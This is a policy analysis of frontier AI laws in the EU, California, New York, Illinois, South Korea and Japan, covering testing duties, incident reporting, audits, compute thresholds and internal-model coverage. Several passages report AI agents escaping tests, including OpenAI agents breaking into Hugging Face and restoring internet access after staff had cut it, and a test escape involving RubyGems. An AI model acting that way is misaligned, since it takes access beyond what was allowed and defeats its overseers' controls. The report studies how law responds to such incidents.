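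GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that this freedom makes it hard for the AI Office to compare findings on biological risk, because companies use different methods, comparison groups and reporting formats. Companies have also tested the ordinary public product more than the programmes that give trusted users more of a model's abilities. In the Heron example, another company could begin its Tier 2 at 40 points and release an identical model to the public, and both companies would have followed their own frameworks.

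The code puts some checks on the company's judgement. At least one senior executive must monitor how the company manages systemic risk, and that person may not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a checklist for dividing these responsibilities and compares the arrangement with good practice in other safety-critical industries. The executive still works for the company, so the more important check is the AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. It can compare the Model Report with the tests behind it and challenge a weak justification.

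The drafters never presented the code as sufficient by itself. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, although they believed the chapter was the best framework of its kind in the world. They called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, higher pay for technical experts, a team to follow frontier developments and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. These requests are a fair answer to the critics only if the Commission meets them, because an understaffed office would have to take most companies' justifications on trust.

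Meta made the opposite complaint. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also said this over-reach would hold back frontier model development in Europe, Kroet (2025) reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. The Commission nevertheless kept to its timetable, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

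The official reply is that the code only helps companies meet duties they already have. The law firm Paul Weiss quotes a description of the code as helping with these duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". The reply is right about the code's legal status, since signing is voluntary, but Kaplan has a point about its content. Article 55 requires adversarial testing without specifying who must do it, whereas the code normally requires outsiders to take part. Article 55 also doesn't include risk tiers or a two-day deadline.

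Companies need details of this kind because they can't comply with "without undue delay" until they know roughly how long that is. The requirement for outside evaluation is harder to describe as a clarification. The code also puts pressure on companies that do not sign it. Kroet reports that they will face more inspections, and according to GovAI, the code informs how the Commission judges their alternative methods. Meta can refuse to sign, but it will probably still have to explain why its own approach is as good as the code's.

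Both criticisms can be correct, because the code sets detailed rules for procedure but no limit on the risk itself. The European Commission says the AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027.

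## What do laws in the United States and Asia require?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves companies much more freedom than the EU's code of practice. A large developer must publish its own safety framework and follow it, but the state does not choose the tests or set a limit on the risk. New York and Illinois have copied most of the law, and Illinois also requires an outside audit.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in September 2024 and commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which came out in June 2025 (*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS). Under the report's "trust but verify" principle, companies choose their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. In July 2025, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, rebuilt SB 53 around that principle (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into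 Landmark Transparency Measure*).

### What California makes companies publish

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above a compute threshold. Each of these companies must describe in a framework how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks from models that only its staff use (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

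The framework needs to cover only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot whose poison recipes might kill a few people at a time falls outside this definition.

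The law requires a company to explain how it assesses dangerous abilities and then to do what it has promised, but it doesn't mention red-teaming. If a company promises in its framework to run a trial with 40 volunteers who use the model and 40 who do not, it breaks the law by skipping the trial. A company could apparently also comply with a much less rigorous assessment, such as a meeting between two engineers, if that was all it had promised.

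A company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can say so. According to CSIS, legislators amended the bill in July 2025 to require hiring an outside evaluator, but removed that requirement before the final vote.

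A system card can serve as the transparency report, so companies that already published detailed ones had little new to write. But SB 53 now prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

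Models that only staff use get less public scrutiny. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer group. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

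### The break-in that California did not count

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result;
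- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The state concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet this threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody was hurt, and no one has suggested damage anywhere near $1 billion. The best argument for reporting it would have been that the agents restored internet access after staff had rebuilt the service they were using. That looks like getting around a control, but the state would also have had to find that the agents used deception and that their conduct showed a materially higher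 risk of catastrophe. Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have accepted his original bill.

The EU's code of practice has a lower reporting threshold than SB 53, since it requires a report after a serious cybersecurity breach or a single death. If someone used a chatbot's recipe to fatally poison three people, the developer would have to report the deaths under the code but probably not under SB 53.

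Under California's narrow definition, officials don't have to sort through hundreds of minor faults. But they may learn of a dangerous pattern only after it has killed someone, even though near misses are often the best warning. The public will learn little about the incidents that companies do report, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information about them once a year, starting in January 2027.

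### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 relies partly on employees to report problems, because outsiders see so little. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Their directors and officers receive employees' reports each quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

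An employee who sues has a fairly strong position. Once the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

The weakness of California's special whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but a contractor would not, and an engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices that agents have reached the internet might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.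 "Illusion" is too strong, because the covered employees do have protection and the state's general whistleblower law still protects others who report a violation. But people outside the safety team are sometimes the first to see a problem, and they have to rely on that older law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a text much closer to California's law, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*. The new text dropped the ban on release, broader incident reporting and higher fines. When Hochul signed the law that December, she announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3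 million for later ones.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The table compares the duties of large developers under SB 53, the 2026 text of RAISE in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
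| Duty to test | No specific test; the company must follow its own framework | The same, but the framework must describe the company's methods "in detail" | The same as California |
| Outside audit | None; the company discloses how far outside evaluators took part | None; same disclosure | Yearly audit of compliance, plus the same disclosure |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies |
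| Internal use | Covered by the framework; risk summaries to the state every three months or on the company's own reasonable schedule | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | The same as New York |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for most duties; January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit |

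All three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, which limits the benefit of the 72-hour deadline. An event like the Hugging Face break-in would probably not be reportable in New York or Illinois either. For incidents that do qualify, the 72 hours begin in both states when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it has less room to delay reporting by investigating until it is certain.

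New York's RAISE Act creates a new office within the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. The office can also add transparency requirements by regulation. The act adds no whistleblower protection, probably because existing New York law may already apply, as Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest.

From January 2027, Illinois will also require large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The state will know from the filings which companies it has to supervise, but registration does not depend on test results.

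### How the Illinois audit will work

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

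The Illinois Act does not require auditors to hold a state licence. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. It is less clear whether a security company that already earns fees for red-teaming a developer's models could also audit that developer, because the Act does not define "financial interest".

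The auditor checks whether the company complies with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and truthful statements. That section requires a company to follow its own framework, so the audit also covers the promises in the framework. The auditor does not have to test the model again or decide whether the company's thresholds are safe.

Suppose a chatbot maker had promised in its framework to withhold any model that raised novices' success at making a chemical weapon by at least 10 percentage points. An auditor could request the trial records, find a 12-point increase, and report that the company had broken its promise by launching the model. If the framework had set the threshold at 40 points, the same launch would pass the audit. The auditor can recommend better ways to ensure compliance, but the Act gives no standard for judging whether 40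 points is too high.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. However, the company may require auditors to read these materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits protect secrets, but they could make it hard to check a long test record or to reconstruct a disputed finding later.

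The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied and explain any material departures. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The auditor must describe the method, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

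The company receives the full report first. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company can still make the redactions that the Act permits, so an official investigating a bad audit may have to work from a version the company has edited. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies held by the state from public disclosure. This suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, but the Act does not give officials a clear right to demand one.

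Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, WTTW News reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. This is a weak objection to the law that passed, which does not require an audit of companies with revenue below $500 million. Kudon also complained that Illinois had broken with the plan for three states to follow the same framework. He was right, but auditing a framework that California and New York also require adds much less work than conflicting rules would.

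*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York also considered requiring an audit but dropped the requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. The Illinois requirement survived fierce lobbying, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join.

### California registers auditors but does not require audits

Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and compliance. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The advocacy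 group's three states also include Virginia, which has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

Neither California law requires developers to undergo an audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits", and that safety audits work best when auditors have a defined standard to audit against. OpenAI welcomed the laws but said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally.

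Setting up the register first should make it harder for companies to choose a lenient auditor if audits later become compulsory. Illinois has no such protection yet, but it has until 2028 to see what standards California develops. In California, however, the companies that most need an audit can decline one until another law requires it.

Newsom has since ordered agencies to implement both laws faster. On November 18, his administration recommended mandatory outside testing and state-set safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations would need legislation.

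### Would SB 53 work as a national standard?

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to avoid both regulating AI too early, which may lock in useless rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law makes companies produce evidence now that can inform better rules later. But how much evidence California gets will depend on how it puts the law into practice, including which companies it covers, how much detail it expects in a framework, and which incident reports it looks at first.

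The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California still needs more capable evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The Hugging Face case is especially good evidence of the need for incident information. The Carnegie report's judgment of the general approach deserves a little more caution, because one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the California Report that recommended that approach. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.

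Earlier in the year, Phillips-Robins and Singer had raised a more basic problem. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE explains how officials should analyse the reports that companies send them. An emergency office that receives a summary of a model's sabotage risk needs someone who can judge whether its argument is sound. Otherwise, the state learns very little from the summary, even though the company has complied with the law.

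Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 is a good first step but would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It identifies four gaps:

- **Verification.** Nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
- **Standards.** A company could promise to do almost nothing, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new policy.
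- **Updating.** California's legislature can amend its law quickly, but Congress may take years. A federal agency would need the power to change which models and incidents the law covers.
- **Emergencies.** Officials who learn of an imminent catastrophe gain no power under SB 53 to stop it. If a company finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, the law itself does not require it to reduce the risk.

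A company must still apply any safeguards it has promised in its framework, but the company wrote that promise itself, which raises the problem of standards again. If a developer loosened its framework as Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, SB 53 would require it only to publish a justification within 30 days.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues instead in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Recent test results support that premise. If a law passed in early 2026 had required companies to use a particular hacking test, it might already be useless, now that the best models have solved several such tests. This is a good argument against writing tests into a statute, but a weaker one against ARI's proposal that an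 agency set the standards and revise them.

The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a government agency could keep its standards up to date and judge companies' evidence competently. ARI has the better case on verification, though, and even the California Report supports it. ARI quotes the report's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and its call for independent checks on companies' claims. SB 53 put the report's disclosure rules into law but left out compulsory independent checks. Illinois has partly filled that gap. No state has filled the gap in standards, since New York removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases before its law took effect.

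### South Korea and Japan

China sets numerical pass marks for chatbots, while South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, imposes a broader duty to manage risk. Article 32 of the Act requires companies whose systems exceed a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

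The Act does not require red-teaming, an outside evaluator or any particular score, although a company can hardly assess a frontier system's risks without testing it. It is stricter than SB 53 in that the law itself imposes the duty to reduce risks, rather than a framework the company wrote. Its penalties are much smaller, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. An order to correct or suspend a service would matter far more to a large developer than a fine.

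The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Operators must have a risk-management plan, human oversight and records of their safety measures. They only have to make an effort to assess the AI's effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 to promote AI rather than restrict it. The Act does not require companies to test models before release, and it contains no fines. It directs the government to draw up a national AI plan and guidelines, and asks companies to cooperate with official policy. If an AI system violates people's rights, officials can investigate and advise the company.

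Japan's AI Safety Institute has published a voluntary guide to red-teaming. This approach costs developers little and may suit a country that mostly builds products on models trained elsewhere. However, the Act gives officials no way to make a company test its model.

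## Which models and companies should the rules cover?

A regulator can't test every AI model to find out which ones need testing. The research group Epoch AI has more than 3,700 models in its database, and even one uplift trial with 80 volunteers takes time and money. A company also needs to know before training starts whether the law will apply, so that it can arrange for testers and plan safeguards. Laws therefore begin with a simple first filter, usually a number that the company can work out from its own plans or accounts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools".

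### How to count training compute

The most common filter is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model, the usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

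A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is about this size, took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Both figures are above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and well below the 10<sup>26</sup> in California's SB 53. Such a model would subject its developer to all of the EU's systemic-risk duties but none of SB 53's.

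A developer can do this calculation easily, but outsiders often can't, because many companies publish neither number. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below it. The regulator therefore has to rely on the company's records for models near a threshold.

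### How many models are above each line?

Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch could not be sure. The 33 models came from 12 developers, so a regulator's workload depends less on the number of models than on how much each developer's models have in common.

The number of models above the compute thresholds is expected to rise steeply. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above California's. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicts about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its slower and faster scenarios for 2027 give 10 and 80, so the middle figure is a poor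 basis for a regulator's budget. The forecasts include some models that will never be on sale in Europe or America, and they leave out most modified versions.

A fixed line will thus cover more and more models that are far behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving line, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this line would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But to be sure whether its model was covered, a company would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they may keep secret. A dangerous model could also stop being covered just because someone else had trained one with more compute.

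### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

Compute was a reasonable stand-in for ability when the best models were the biggest, but better algorithms weaken the link. If methods become three times as efficient every year, as Anthropic's policy assumes they normally do, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, California's threshold, could be matched in three years with about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below Europe's threshold.

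There is already some evidence that frontier models can fall below a compute threshold. The California Report named DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the frontier models of March 2025, but neither is on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The think tank CEPS (2026) says Chinese laboratories have built models close to the frontier at a fraction of American compute costs, and with weaker safeguards.

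Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model may acquire much of the large one's skill. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates one trillion tokens of training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. Generating each token takes the two operations per parameter needed for prediction, or 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in all. Training the small model on 15 trillion tokens, including these, takes another 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The preamble to the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data as part of training, so the total is about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than a sixth of the EU threshold.

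A model's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses when it runs. A model that reasons for longer, or works for hours as an agent, can do more than its training compute would suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would have failed on AISI's Zero Energy network under a two-hour limit, even though its training compute would have been the same. For this reason, Epoch AI gave up estimating the compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their test scores. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that agentic inference capacity, roughly the capacity to run AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

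The filter is still useful because training compute is the only common measure that can help predict a model's ability before the model exists. But falling below the threshold isn't good evidence that a model is safe.

### When someone else changes the model

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that under the AI Act, a business that modifies another company's model can itself become a provider, with a provider's duties. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines say this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and the model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

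For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a company would take on the duties only if its extra training alone were enough to cross the EU line. That is reasonable for a hospital that tunes a model on its own records, since it would be absurd to make the hospital run tests for nerve agents. The test works much less well for the poison chatbot, because stripping the refusals out of a downloaded open model takes very little computing and would not make someone a provider. Giving a model web access and other tools uses no training compute, though it may add more to what the model can do than months of tuning.

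California adds later training to a model's compute total, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. This stops a developer from splitting one large training run into several small ones, but it also misses changes that take little compute. In both places, only the original developer is likely to test for such changes, and it has to do so before releasing the weights.

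### Alternatives to compute

Lawmakers have tried or proposed several other filters, often in combination with compute.

| Filter | Where it appears | When the company knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | SB 53 and the Illinois law, whose main duties need more than $500 million a year | Before training |
| Training cost | SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, at $100 million | Roughly, before training |
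| Number of users | AI Act, as one factor in designating a model | After release |
| Measured ability | AI Act's underlying definition of systemic risk; OpenAI's proposal for national rules | After testing |
| Designation by a regulator | AI Act, by the European Commission | When the regulator decides |

A revenue threshold is easy to check and exempts small firms, but it measures whether a company can afford to comply. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would be exempt from SB 53's main duties, whatever its models could do. A threshold based on training cost would cover that laboratory, but as computing gets cheaper, a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations can eventually fall below a fixed dollar amount.

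The number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow with use, such as manipulation, but nearly irrelevant for biological weapons, where one user may be enough. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists 10,000 registered business users beside the compute threshold, as if either triggered the EU's duties. In the Act's annex, that number only creates a presumption that a model has wide reach, which the Commission weighs with other factors.

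Legislators care about what a model can do. The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities, and its compute threshold only creates a presumption, which a company can try to rebut. But capabilities can't be the first filter, because measuring them requires testing the model. Using them first would also reward weak elicitation, since the law would not apply to a company whose testers gave up early. Capabilities work better as a second filter. Any developer above a fairly low compute threshold could run a set of quick standard tests, and only those with worrying results would have to run the expensive ones.

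Designation can correct mistakes in either direction. The Commission may designate a model below the 10<sup>25</sup> compute line as a systemic risk, and under its guidance a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can also change the compute line without a new act of parliament. But designation creates uncertainty for companies and depends heavily on officials noticing the right model in time. Combining a compute line with designation still looks better than relying on any one filter, because companies can plan around the number and the regulator can reach a small model that turns out to be dangerous. The California Report argues that officials should be able to replace the measure itself, as well as the number.

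### Models that never leave the company

These filters leave open whether the rules cover a model before it goes on sale, or one that is never sold. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU's inquiry into that incident and Anthropic's has made this academic question a practical one.

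**The case that the Act does not apply.** Article 2 covers companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models". Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and another clause of Article 2 exempts testing before then. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said lawmakers had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one put into service (reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

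There is a case that the rules cover models before they are on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) had described this view a year earlier, before the incidents. The code of practice also asks signatories to manage risks along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before a model is on the market.

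Pistillo points out that the lifecycle argument answers a different question. It settles when the duties begin for a model that the Act covers, but not whether the Act covers a model that the company never sells. For that, Pistillo offers a longer route through the text:

1. Under Article 3, a company puts an AI system "into service" if it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
2. To be useful inside a company, a model normally has to become part of a system, with tools and permissions.
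3. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

A developer that gave its Paris office a coding agent built on an unreleased model would then owe the Act's duties for that model. There are exceptions for systems made solely for scientific research, and for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines similarly treat using a model for internal processes outside that second exception as placing it on the market.

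This is the best argument for covering internal models, but it probably doesn't apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Pistillo accepts that the Act arguably excludes research and testing done before a model goes into internal use, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke in.

Bot Mutiny also relays a Commission official's theory that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as with a virus that gets out of a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so an incident there could affect that market. The theory's aim is reasonable, but it conflicts with the Act's wording. The Act describes making a model available as a "supply" in the course of commercial activity, and a company whose agent breaks into someone's servers has not supplied the model to the servers' owner. The Commission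 has a stronger case for any model already on sale in the EU at the time of the test, because the testing exemption ends once a model is on the market.

The Commission is nevertheless acting on its own reading. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a test escape in May, which involved the software library RubyGems. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model before its release. Until a court rules or legislators amend the text, a company can reasonably argue for either answer.

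American state law largely avoids the question of whether a model is on the market. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from "internal use", and Illinois lists development itself among the activities it regulates, according to Huxiu. In both states, however, a company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. In the Hugging Face break-in, Europe's difficulty was whether its law covered internal models. California's law did cover them, but its definition of an incident was too narrow to make the company report what the models did.

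## How do governments act on test results?

Suppose that a week before a chatbot's launch, testers find that it gives people with no chemistry training a working recipe for a poison. In Britain, AISI could warn the company but not stop the launch. In the EU, the Commission could order the company to reduce the risk or keep the underlying model off the market. The United States has no federal law written for such cases. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models uses hacking ability to decide which models it covers, so the recipe would not bring the chatbot under it. The Commerce Department might still try export controls, which it used that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

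| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials see | Models that developers volunteer; warnings from other companies | Models that developers volunteer | Companies' reports, answers to formal requests and, on demand, the model itself |
| Who decides | The developer, unless the Commerce Department steps in | The developer | The developer, unless the Commission steps in |
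| What officials can order | Nothing under the June order; an export licence, on disputed legal grounds | AISI can order nothing | Fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| How a developer can object | Negotiate or sue | There is no order to contest | Talks before an order, and the EU's courts |
| What the public learns | The text of the June order, but not the testing framework | Some of AISI's results | The rules, but little about individual cases |

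### Voluntary testing in the United States

CAISI has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024, and many other leading laboratories joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The laboratories take part voluntarily. The early agreements gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

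Trump's order of June 2 put the security agencies in charge of a second channel. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must score to become a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The review therefore comes before the first limited release, which may be well before the public launch.

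The order has no rule for what happens if officials dislike what they find. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gives companies no rights enforceable in court. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme this way without an existing statutory power or a new act of Congress.

The Congressional Research Service noted that a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The James Madison Institute still favours voluntary testing. It argues that a few weeks with a new model would give CAISI time to identify threats and coordinate a response without any new law, whereas a regulatory choke point would inevitably become "a tool of political power". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce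 Department showed that it could create a choke point without a new law.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stricter safeguards. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

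On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the possibility of a jailbreak with officials including the Treasury secretary, Lawfare reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. The next afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone.

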